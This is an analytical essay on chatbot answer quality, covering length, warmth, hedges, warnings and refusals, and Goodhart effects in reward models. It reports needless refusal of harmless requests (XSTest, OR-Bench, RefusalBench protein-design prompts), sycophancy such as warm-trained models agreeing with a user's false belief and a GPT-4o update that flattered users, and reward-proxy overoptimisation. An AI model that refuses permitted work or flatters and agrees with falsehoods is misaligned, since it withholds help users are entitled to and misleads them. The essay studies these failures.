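A detail is worth including if the chance that the reader needs it, multiplied by the good it would then do, outweighs all these drawbacks. A third remark about mattresses probably fails this test, but a warning that matters to one reader in fifty may pass if ignoring it could put that reader in hospital.

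A writer can save reading time without losing detail by removing repetition. Models asked to be brief don't always manage this. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, also dropped some critical items.

### Short replies about pictures

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models 300 questions about 93 pictures, sorted each model's replies to the user into five groups by length, and measured the accuracy of each group. In some conversations the model received all the evidence in one turn, and in others it received the question or the picture piece by piece over several turns. The table shows average accuracy for eleven open models.

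| Length of reply | Shortest fifth | Second | Middle | Fourth | Longest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in one turn | 55.8% | 57.7% | 58.9% | 54.4% | 40.8% |
| Evidence over several turns | 49.3% | 48.4% | 46.5% | 44.7% | 41.0% |

When models received all the evidence in one turn, accuracy rose by 3 points as replies got longer, then fell by 18. The fall was much more consistent across models than the rise. Of the five length groups, the longest replies were the least accurate for all eleven models, but the most accurate group varied. It was the second-longest for five models, the middle for three, the second-shortest for two and the shortest for one.

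When the evidence arrived over several turns, accuracy fell from the shortest group onwards, without first rising to a peak. Teja and colleagues suggest that a model with all the evidence can use extra words to describe the objects and check how they relate, while one that has seen only fragments has no complete scene to reason about and mostly adds hedging. They therefore warn against a blanket length penalty, which would remove useful reasoning along with the hedging.

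They did not test this explanation by changing the length of the replies, and other explanations are possible. The groups pool different questions, so the hardest questions may have drawn the longest replies. The one-turn conversations also seem to mix whole pictures with pictures split into separate layers. The models were much less accurate on the split pictures (42% against 60%). If those pictures drew longer replies, accuracy would fall in the longest group even if length did no harm.

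The replies were also very short, averaging about 18 characters (a few words) for single-turn questions, so some of the "long" replies may have been only a sentence or two. Even if extra words caused the whole decline, the result would show that length can hurt a factual answer about a picture, but not at what length an explanation for a patient or a student becomes too long.

### When longer answers do better

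Other studies find that longer answers do better. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default and detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios in Chinese. The median response from DeepSeek-V4-Pro grew from about 500 characters when concise to 1,900 when detailed, and the median from Qwen3.8-Max grew from about 800 to 2,500. Doctors wrote the scoring criteria, and the share of available points that a response earned rose by about 5.8 percentage points for every 1,000 extra characters.

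This is stronger evidence than comparing answers that happened to be long or short. Each model answered the same cases at all three settings, so harder cases can't explain the difference. The score also reflects some of the harm from extra claims, because a response with a safety-critical error earned no points for that case. The added material apparently gained more points than such errors lost.

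It is less clear how useful the added material was to a doctor. Some of the criteria required a response to state a clinical rule and name a source for it, although the prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case. A short response could therefore reach the right conclusion and still lose those points. Zhao and colleagues defend these criteria by arguing that a named source lets a clinician check the recommendation, which is a real benefit. But the score doesn't account for reading time or the chance that a busy doctor will miss the key finding in a response five times as long as necessary.

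The longer responses probably covered more, and the score probably counted this benefit but left out most of the drawbacks of length. The results therefore can't rule out that true quality peaks somewhere between 500 and 2,500 characters. Zhao and colleagues also summarize the effect as a single slope, which would not show whether going from default to detailed responses raised the score less than going from concise to default. The effect of length was modest compared with the differences between models. When they adjusted the scores of ten models for length, the ranking on cases based on real laboratory reports did not change.

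More PRISM participants asked for longer answers than for shorter ones, and more praised detail (32%) than brevity (12%). Chen and colleagues' search rules missed about four in five requests of each kind, so the true shares of participants who made these requests are probably higher, and the ratio between them is uncertain.

A request for more or less detail shows whether an answer was too short or too long, but not by how much. Someone who gets a typical PRISM answer of 57 words and asks for more might be happy with 150 words and annoyed by 900. If most of the answers were too short, that would explain both the requests for more and the higher ratings for longer answers, without any bias towards length.

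The link between length and ratings varies a lot between settings and between people. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.6 more rating points when people compared first answers from several models, but only 1.8 more in later turns, when both answers came from the same model. On Chen and colleagues' estimates, the 5.6 points would shrink to about nothing for someone who had asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations. This is an extrapolation, since few participants were so consistent, but it suggests that a length most people like can be too long for a minority who repeatedly ask for shorter answers.

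### Testing readers

An experiment could show whether longer answers help readers or are just scored generously. It would give different readers the same answer at three or more lengths, then test what they understood or what they decided to do. For the question about sleep, it might test whether readers can name the most important habit and say when to see a doctor. To separate detail from padding, some of the longer versions would add information and others would only use more words. Recording reading time would show whether a small gain in understanding took several extra minutes.

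Producing the answers is difficult because models often miss the length they are told to hit. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for responses of set lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). Its two main measures compare the requested length with the actual one, and neither measures quality. A response of exactly the right length scores 100, one 20% too long scores 67, and one 20% too short scores 37. When the task was to match a length exactly, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. Newer models may do better, but a researcher would still need to count the words in every response before drawing a curve.

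The problem is worst at long requested lengths, where a fall in quality would be most interesting. When models were asked for 8,192 words, more than 10% of responses on average used what Zhang and colleagues call lazy strategies, such as stopping early or refusing the task. If readers learned little from such responses, the cause could be the missing text rather than the length.

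## Politeness and warmth

Polite phrases usually add only a line or two to an answer. A more serious risk is that a model trained to sound friendlier will also correct people less often. Researchers disagree about whether the friendliness or the training causes this.

### Four kinds of friendliness

Suppose someone writes, "I've been sleeping badly, so I drink a coffee at six to get through the evening. Is that fine?" A friendly answer could include any of these sentences.

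| Kind | Example | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy | "Thanks for explaining that." | Almost nothing |
| Warmth | "That sounds exhausting." | Sympathy, but nothing about coffee |
| Praise | "You've clearly thought hard about this." | A judgement of the user, which may be false |
| Agreement | "Yes, coffee at six is fine." | Advice, which here is probably bad |

Courtesy and warm wording are surface features, because anyone can count thank-yous and sympathetic phrases. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of the user's qualities, performance or work. Praise is only partly a surface feature, because a program can count it, but someone has to judge the work to know whether the user deserved it.

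Agreement changes what an answer says, so it isn't a surface feature. Because agreement is often correct, *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) counts it as sycophantic only if the model repeats a user's false claim despite giving the right answer to a neutral version of the question. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) warns that developers who treat politeness as a form of sycophancy may remove behaviour that helps people.

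### What courtesy adds and what it costs

A little courtesy can make an answer more useful even though it adds no information. People who worry that their question is stupid may be more likely to ask a follow-up if the first reply is kind, and a correction is easier to accept when it doesn't sound like a rebuke. One courteous sentence can probably provide most of this benefit, so a second and third add little.

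A 15-word polite opening makes a 150-word answer 10% longer but a 20-word answer 75% longer, and the reader has to get past it in every reply.

Courtesy can also soften a correction so much that the reader misses it. "Coffee at six is probably keeping you awake" is clear. The reply "Lots of people enjoy an evening coffee, and you know your body best, though some find that cutting down helps" contains nothing false and doesn't quite agree with the user, but many readers would keep drinking coffee in the evening after reading it.

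Praise becomes less informative the more freely a model gives it. Suppose half the essays shown to a chatbot are good. If it praises 90% of the good essays and 30% of the weak ones, a praised essay has a 75% chance of being good. If it praises 95% of the good ones and 90% of the weak ones, the chance is only 51%, so the praise is almost useless as feedback.

Vennemeyer and colleagues found that current models adjust their praise only weakly to what the user deserves. They measured the praise in each response by scoring the strength of each remark and adding up the scores. They then estimated the deserved amount from the quality of the contribution and the user's likely ability, so that a child who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who does. From the least deserving tenth of cases to the most deserving tenth, the deserved amount rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but GPT-5.4's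 average praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87.

The size of that gap depends on a formula that the researchers fitted to their own judgements of what was excessive. They found excessive praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's responses about moral reasoning and in none of its responses to economics questions. The study didn't test whether the praise misled anyone, and its measure doesn't penalise too little praise, so it can't show how much praise is best.

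### Training models to be warmer

The main evidence that warmth makes answers less accurate comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite all 3,667 responses in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten conversations. The models ranged from Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o.

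An earlier version of *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) includes the rewriting instructions, which required much more than courtesy. They called for the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with reassurance and validation of the user's feelings. The experiment therefore tests a whole style, part of which is already close to agreeing with the user.

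Ibrahim and colleagues gave the original and warm models 500 questions each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The paper's headline figure is a rise in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average rise on plain questions was 7.4 points, ranging from 4.9 for general knowledge to 8.6 for medicine. The average rise was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness and 11.0 when the user also expressed a wrong belief. In the paper's example, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

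The researchers checked several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This suggests that fine-tuning had not damaged the models in general. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their responses were 16% shorter on average, but adjusting for length reduced the 7.4-point increase only to 7.0. That adjustment may miss part of the problem, because a shorter response that also includes sympathy has less room for facts.

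In the most important check, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the five models on a cold version of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional responses. The changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. If fine-tuning on these conversations were enough to cause the errors, the cold models should have become less accurate too. But the cold responses were more direct as well as less warm, and their directness may have prevented errors that the fine-tuning would otherwise have caused.

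### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested for such damage in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same source, once with the original responses as a control and once with warm rewrites. The table shows average accuracy across the three models.

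| Test | Before fine-tuning | After original responses | After warm responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medicine | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Training on the original responses lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame the training data, which consist of long conversations unlike the short factual questions in the tests. They also trained the models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. When these examples had warm responses, accuracy on all three tests ended within 3 points of where it had started.

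Warm training still seemed to make models less honest in that second experiment. One test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its own answer to a neutral question. After warm training, the three models' honesty scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55%. When trained on the same questions with a tone suited to each subject, they scored 42%, 51% and 62% respectively. Without a tone-neutral version to compare, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the new data, but the models scored lower when trained to use a warm tone for everything than when trained to use it selectively.

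The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ibrahim and colleagues trained cold versions of only their three largest models, and Shi and colleagues trained only small ones, so no model went through both checks. Small models may be easier to damage. Shi and colleagues also used nearly ten times as many conversations, so their training could have changed the models more.

Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the test in which users state a wrong belief. Their test of sycophancy used opinions about philosophy, politics and language research. Before any fine-tuning, the models already gave the user's view in more than 93% of cases, so warmth could hardly have raised that figure. Their results are good evidence that the data can cause factual errors, but they are little evidence of whether warmth makes a model agree with false claims.

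In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the warmth of Llama-3.1-70B without changing its parameters. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it wrote. Adding more of the pattern made the model friendlier and more personal, and subtracting it made the model colder. Within the range they later used with the public, scores on most of twelve standard tests stayed within 2 to 5% of normal. But over a slightly wider range, the sycophancy score rose from 37% at the coldest setting to 89% at the warmest.

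*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found the same link in reverse, since steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm. Warmth therefore seems more closely linked to agreement than to factual errors in general. Steering doesn't entirely remove the influence of training data, because researchers derive the steering pattern from example conversations that may themselves combine warmth with agreement.

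### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Results from the usual tests looked good before the launch, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched the update. It later called that decision "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*,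 OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This looks like overshoot. OpenAI had wanted to improve the model's personality, and it fixed the problem by restoring the previous version, which was still friendly. But it had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and published no measurements of quality in either account. The harm it describes also came mainly from flattery and agreement, so the episode is not evidence that ordinary courtesy had gone too far.

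### Is there a best amount of warmth?

There is little evidence that quality rises and then falls as politeness or warmth increases. Comparing a warm model with the original gives only two points, too few to show a peak. Ibrahim and colleagues also tested cold versions of three models, which adds a third point. The cold versions were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate, and the warm versions were less accurate, so accuracy did not clearly rise before it fell. Accuracy also doesn't measure any comfort or encouragement a reader gets from a warmer answer.

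Shi and colleagues tried four levels of warmth by changing only the model's instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on some of their tests.

| Model and test | Minimal | Light | Moderate | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, maths | 91.5 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 75.6 | 76.2 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 55.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 51.6 |
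| Llama-3.1-8B, misconceptions | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 67.7 |

Three of these rows are highest at "light", but the rises are tiny. On the 500 medical questions, light warmth gained GPT-4o-mini three correct answers and Llama five, which could easily be chance. Several other tests also peaked at "light". The clearest case was Llama's maths score, which rose from 39.0% to 43.6% and then fell back to 39.0% with extreme warmth. But a longer set of warm instructions raised the same score to 64.6%, and Shi and colleagues think its detail helped the model organize its reasoning. The smaller rise may therefore have little to do with warmth. GPT-4o-mini's coding score, by contrast, was higher with extreme warmth (84%) than with minimal warmth (69%). The instructions for the first three levels also asked for accurate answers, while the extreme version didn't mention accuracy and made emotional connection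 the highest priority. This difference alone could explain some of the drops in score at the extreme level.

Kirk and colleagues have the best evidence that more warmth stops helping after a point, but this evidence is about how much people like a model, not how good its answers are. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a model, steered to be anywhere from cold and formal to very warm and personal. Participants had short conversations with it every weekday for four weeks. People found the second-warmest version the most likeable and engaging, and the warmest version less so. The drop may not be due to wording, because the warmer versions also joked, described feelings and claimed to have had their own experiences.

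Participants rated the warmer versions about as helpful overall as the colder ones, with a difference of 0.2 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval −1.9 to 2.3). They found the warmer versions more engaging, but that lead shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Sycophancy kept rising with warmth past the point where people liked the model most. A developer who chose the level of warmth people liked most would therefore get a model more sycophantic than the unsteered original.

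## Caution: hedges, warnings and refusals

A chatbot can be cautious by admitting doubt, warning of a danger or declining to answer. All three can protect a reader, but only when they are used where they are needed. If a chatbot marks every sentence as uncertain, the reader can't tell which ones to check.

### Three forms of caution

A *hedge* marks a claim as uncertain, as in "Melatonin probably won't help much here." The reader should then rely less on that claim, or check it. A *warning* points out a risk in acting on the answer, even if the answer is right, as in "Don't take these tablets with alcohol." A *refusal* withholds some or all of what the user asked for, usually because the information could help someone do harm.

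A program can count hedging words, warning phrases and refusals, but a refusal also removes content, and warnings can too. Under the guide for human raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a response is a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, or if it dwells on risks instead of answering.

Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people hedge to be polite or to avoid blame, as well as to express doubt. Hedging words are also vague. In research the paper reviews, people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance.

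### When a hedge is worth adding

Suppose a hedge on a wrong claim is worth 3 points, because it stops some readers from acting on a mistake. A hedge on a right claim costs 1 point, because some readers then ignore good advice. If a claim has probability *p* of being right, the expected value of hedging it is

3(1 − p) − p = 3 − 4p,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 0.75. The threshold depends on the stakes. If hedging a wrong drug dose were worth 19 points, it would pay to hedge any dose with less than a 95% chance of being right.

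Now suppose a model's claims have chances of being right spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and it hedges every claim below some cut-off *c*. Adding up 3 − 4p over the hedged claims gives an average value, per claim, of

6c − 4c² − 2.

| Cut-off | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims hedged | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Value if readers heed every hedge | 0 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0 |
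| Value if readers discount frequent hedges | 0 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |

If readers heed every hedge, the value rises to 0.25 when the model hedges half of its claims, then falls back to zero when it hedges all of them. The value rises only because the model hedges its most doubtful claims first. If it hedged half of its claims at random, the gains and losses would cancel and the value would be zero. If it hedged the half most likely to be right, the value would be −0.25. If the model could identify exactly which claims were wrong, hedging only those, a quarter of the total, would raise the value to 0.75.

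The last row of the table assumes readers learn to ignore hedges they see all the time. If a model hedges half of its claims, each hedge has half its usual effect, and if it hedges all of them, none has any effect. If *h* is the share of claims hedged, the value falls from h(1 − h) to h(1 − h)². It now peaks when the model hedges a third of its claims instead of half, and the peak value drops from 0.25 to 0.15.

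Hedging everything has no net value in both rows. Readers who heed every hedge avoid many mistakes but lose good advice of equal value. Hedges neither help nor harm readers who have stopped paying attention to them, apart from the time spent reading them, but these readers will also miss a hedge that matters.

### What readers do with hedges

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how much the placement of hedges matters. In the study, 210 British adults read recorded exchanges from a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks one and places it on a board the person can't see. The participants chose whether to accept each move. The AI had picked the right piece only 36% of the time, but participants who saw its usual messages accepted 78% of the wrong moves and 79% of the right ones.

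For other participants, the researchers added a precise description of the piece the AI had picked. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 57%, while acceptance of right moves stayed at 79%. Two further groups saw the descriptions and some hedges. For one group, the researchers placed hedges on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The other group saw a hedge wherever the AI's own estimates showed enough doubt about which piece the person meant. The table shows how often participants accepted the moves.

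| Who chose where to hedge | Moves | Description only | With hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, who knew the errors | Wrong, hedged | 59% | 34% |
| AI's own estimates | Wrong, hedged | 57% | 41% |
| AI's own estimates | Right, hedged | 87% | 49% |
| AI's own estimates | Wrong, not hedged | 56% | 62% |

When the researchers chose which moves to hedge, the hedges worked as intended, and acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. The AI's estimates, however, separated right moves from wrong ones in this study no better than a coin toss, so hedges based on them were close to the random hedges in the model.

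The hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. On these figures, someone who judged all 42 would accept about five fewer of each. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the hedges had no net benefit. If accepting a wrong move is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, they were still worth having, mainly because the AI was wrong so often. This calculation is rough, since the drop in acceptance of right moves, from 87% to 49%, comes from only 13 moves, and the drop for wrong moves, from 57% to 41%, was not statistically significant.

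The rise in acceptance of unhedged errors, from 56% to 62%, could also be chance, but a plausible cause is that unhedged statements look more certain once others carry hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that people already treat plain statements as certain. On hard questions about capital cities, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with an expression of certainty. They relied on hedged answers only about 10% of the time.

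Zhou and colleagues also turned the questions into a game of 50 rounds, with 25 people in each version. Players either accepted the AI's answer or chose to look it up, then learned whether they had chosen correctly. When the AI hedged only its wrong answers, players almost completely stopped relying on hedged answers after about 20 rounds. In another version, the AI hedged five right answers in the first 20 rounds. Players chose correctly only 66% of the time in those 20 rounds, but 98% of the time afterwards.

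Misplaced certainty did more lasting damage. When the AI confidently gave five wrong answers early on, players made the right choice in only 86% of the later rounds. They also relied on hedged answers more often than the control group (9% versus 3%), although every hedged answer was wrong.

Experience changed how these players read hedges, as the discount in the model requires. But none of them encountered an AI that hedged everything, so the size of the discount is a guess.

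Even well-placed hedges leave readers of long answers with a lot to check. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that ranks the doubtful passages in an answer, explains the doubt and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people who had limited time, the tool made checking more efficient than confidence marks alone did.

### Too few hedges

Training can also leave a model with too few hedges. Zhou and colleagues found that an open reward model gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Training with that reward model would tend to remove hedges, while rubrics that award points for disclaimers would tend to add them.

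Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. With so many errors, even hedges placed at random would have been worth adding under the model's assumptions.

More recent models do decline some factual questions. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 when answering from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is lower by less than the margin of error. We would expect the extra right and wrong answers to cancel like this if both models decline at close to the rate that gives the highest net score, but the models differ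 in too many other ways for this comparison to establish that such a peak exists.

### Warnings compete for attention

A warning can be worthwhile even when the model is certain, because its value depends on what the reader already knows and is about to do. Someone about to take a sleeping tablet after three glasses of wine needs the warning about alcohol, while someone who never drinks loses a few seconds reading it.

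The larger problem is that each warning draws attention away from the others. Suppose 80% of readers notice a warning about alcohol on its own, but only 40% notice it in a list of six. The other five warnings then have to do enough good to make up for losing half the benefit of the alcohol warning. Warnings about drowsiness and driving might do that, but a reminder that the chatbot is not a doctor probably wouldn't.

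Chen and colleagues found almost no link between caution phrases and perceived safety. One reason may be that counting the phrases gives a warning about alcohol the same weight as a routine reminder.

### Refusing harmless requests

A request to "kill" a frozen computer program is harmless, but a model that reacts to the word may refuse it. XSTest, the first benchmark for such mistakes, contains 250 safe prompts, many of which resemble unsafe ones. A later benchmark, OR-Bench, has 80,000 prompts. In tests of 32 models, the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

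Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from public benchmarks and found that they now pass almost all of the classic tests of needless refusal. But models that do well on those tests may still refuse needlessly on specialist subjects such as biology.

A refusal rate also can't show whether a model refuses the right requests. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 47 sets of three prompts about protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled microbes. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

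Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model tells the prompts apart by subtracting its refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the riskiest ones. Like the value of hedging, this difference is zero for a model that refuses nothing or everything. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, but ranked seventh for how often it refused. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts, so it must have refused more than 80% of the harmless ones, and its score can't be higher than 0.2. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at catching the riskiest requests.

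The score counts every refusal of a high-risk prompt as correct, which is debatable because these prompts describe legitimate research. Someone developing a treatment for a toxin has to study the toxin. Weidener and colleagues therefore wrote 15 more prompts with openly harmful aims. Seven models, including Grok 4.20, refused these every time, but three refused only about 1% of the time. Those three also refused very few of the research prompts, evidently because they rarely refuse anything.

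### What refusals prevent

Suppose 10 out of every 10,000 requests on some subject come from people who intend harm. A model that refuses 99% of those and 2% of the rest will turn away about 10 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones. These refusals are worthwhile if stopping one harmful request matters more than giving 20 useful answers, which is plausible for biological weapons but much less so for lock picking.

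A refusal prevents less harm if the person can find the same information elsewhere. Tests of refusal usually measure how many harmful prompts a model refuses, not how much harm the refusals prevent. Weidener and colleagues say it is still unclear whether strict biology filters keep attackers from getting meaningful help or mainly obstruct research.

Refusing more harmful requests can mean refusing more harmless ones, but a model that is better at telling them apart can improve on both measures. Anthropic reports that, in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. It also reports that Claude Opus 5 handled single harmful requests well and had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal among recent models.

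Developers can also add a filter separate from the model. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, although it gave bad responses to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra filters for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic accepts that these filters will block some harmless uses because it wants a wider safety margin.

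A flagged request doesn't have to end in a refusal. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic as saying that an earlier version, Fable 5, passes flagged requests to a less capable model and tells the user. Anthropic said this left more than 95% of sessions unaffected. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Both figures can be right, because most people never ask such questions, so the average over all sessions is a poor guide to how often a biologist will be affected.

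In 2025, OpenAI introduced a safety training method with GPT-5 that it calls safe completions. Earlier safety training had taught models to answer a request fully if they judged it acceptable and refuse it otherwise. The new training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. If someone asks how many sleeping tablets are too many, the model could give the maximum dose on the label, the signs of an overdose and advice to call for help, without saying how many would kill.

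This method involves judging the answer instead of guessing the user's intentions, so it suits questions that a worried parent and a person in danger might ask in the same words. OpenAI reported that it made models safer and more helpful, especially on questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. The method also makes refusals harder to count, because a partial answer might leave out exactly what a legitimate user needed.

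### When more caution might help

Medical answers show the opposite problem, too little caution. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians rated answers for accuracy and harmlessness. On accuracy, 24% of ratings counted as failures for short cases and 39% for longer ones. On harmlessness, failures rose from 22% to 37%. Yet models refused only about 1.5% of the time on both kinds of case. They escalated, for example by directing someone to urgent care, in 1.1% of responses to short cases and 1.4% of responses to long ones.

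If we treat these failure rates as chances of being wrong and apply the penalties from the hedging model, adding a hedge to every answer would gain about 0.55 points per answer for long cases and lose about 0.05 for short ones. Even a crude rule based on case length might therefore help. But a single hedge on a whole answer doesn't show a clinician which part is wrong. The study also detected caution with simple text rules, which may have missed subtler forms. Some failures came from misread heart tracings, where better image reading would help more than any hedge.

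The paper's title may make the clinicians' preferences sound less safe than they were. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated less harmless themselves in only 4% of votes, and the one they had rated less accurate in 2%. Ties were more common. The chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46% of votes and on accuracy in 39%, so something else must have decided many of those choices.

Differences in refusal and escalation explained almost none of the clinicians' choices, while length, clarity and completeness together explained slightly more than accuracy and harmlessness did. Training a model on these choices would therefore strongly reward fuller answers but barely reward sending more patients to a doctor.

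## Regressional and causal Goodhart: why quality falls short of the score

A reward model trained on clinicians' choices would overrate some answers and underrate others. Its top-scoring answers would be a mix of the best ones and the ones it overrated most, so their quality would fall short of their scores. Selecting more strongly for high scores could also lower quality, depending on how large the errors can get and whether they are related to quality.

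### Selecting errors along with quality

We can write an answer's score as U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the proxy's error. Regressional Goodhart is simplest when the error is independent of quality, so that knowing how good an answer is tells us nothing about how much the proxy overrates it. Gao and colleagues prove that answers with a score of *u* then have an average quality of

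E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The formula is exact if quality and error both follow normal distributions (bell curves). It is a good approximation if quality is normal and the error always stays within a small range.

If quality and error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so an answer that scores 4 points above average is expected to be only 2 points better than average. With both variances equal to 1, a quality of 2 and an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a quality of 4 and no error, because two fairly unusual values are more likely than one extremely unusual one. The gap between score and quality is smaller with a better proxy. If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, the same answer would be expected to be 3.2 points better than average.

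The table shows what this means for best-of-n when both variances are 1 and both averages are zero.

| Answers drawn | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the chosen answer | 0 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Average quality of the chosen answer | 0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Average quality if we could select on quality itself | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality still rises. Gao and colleagues also conclude from the formula that quality would always rise with the score if this were the only mechanism. Quality fell in their own experiments, so either the errors didn't meet the formula's assumptions or something else was also happening. They mainly suspect extremal Goodhart.

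### Is a shortfall enough to count as Goodhart's law?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls regressional Goodhart the simplest and most fundamental kind, and unavoidable with any inexact measure. But this may make the term too broad. Goodhart's law is about a measure that stops working once it becomes a target, not the familiar fact that an imperfect measure gives imperfect results. In the table, the measure never stops working, since each extra point of score brings half a point of quality, however high the score.

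The correlation between score and quality weakens among the selected answers. In the same example, it is 0.71 for all answers, 0.30 for the top 1% by score and 0.25 for the top 0.1%. But average quality rises from 1.9 in the top 1% to 2.4 in the top 0.1%. The correlation drops because the selected answers all have similar scores, so the errors account for most of the remaining differences. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use "benign" for cases where the correlation goes to zero while quality keeps rising.

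The objection therefore seems right about normal errors. A developer who sees only these should expect quality to fall short of the score, but has no reason to stop selecting for higher scores. However, the term "regressional" also covers much larger errors, which can make the relation between score and quality break down.

### Rare but enormous errors

Suppose half of a model's answers are good (V = 1) and half are bad (V = −1). For 99% of answers, the score equals the quality. For the other 1%, whether good or bad, the score is the quality plus a uniformly random error between 10 and 1,000. The table shows what happens if a developer keeps only answers above a minimum score.

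| Minimum score | None | 1 | 5 | 500 | 990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that pass | 100% | 50.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Average quality | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

A minimum score of 1 removes almost all the bad answers. Raising the minimum to 5 removes every answer without an error, and half of those left are bad, so average quality returns to zero. To score at least 500, a good answer needs an error of at least 499 and a bad one at least 501. About 501 good answers pass for every 499 bad ones, so average quality is about 0.002.

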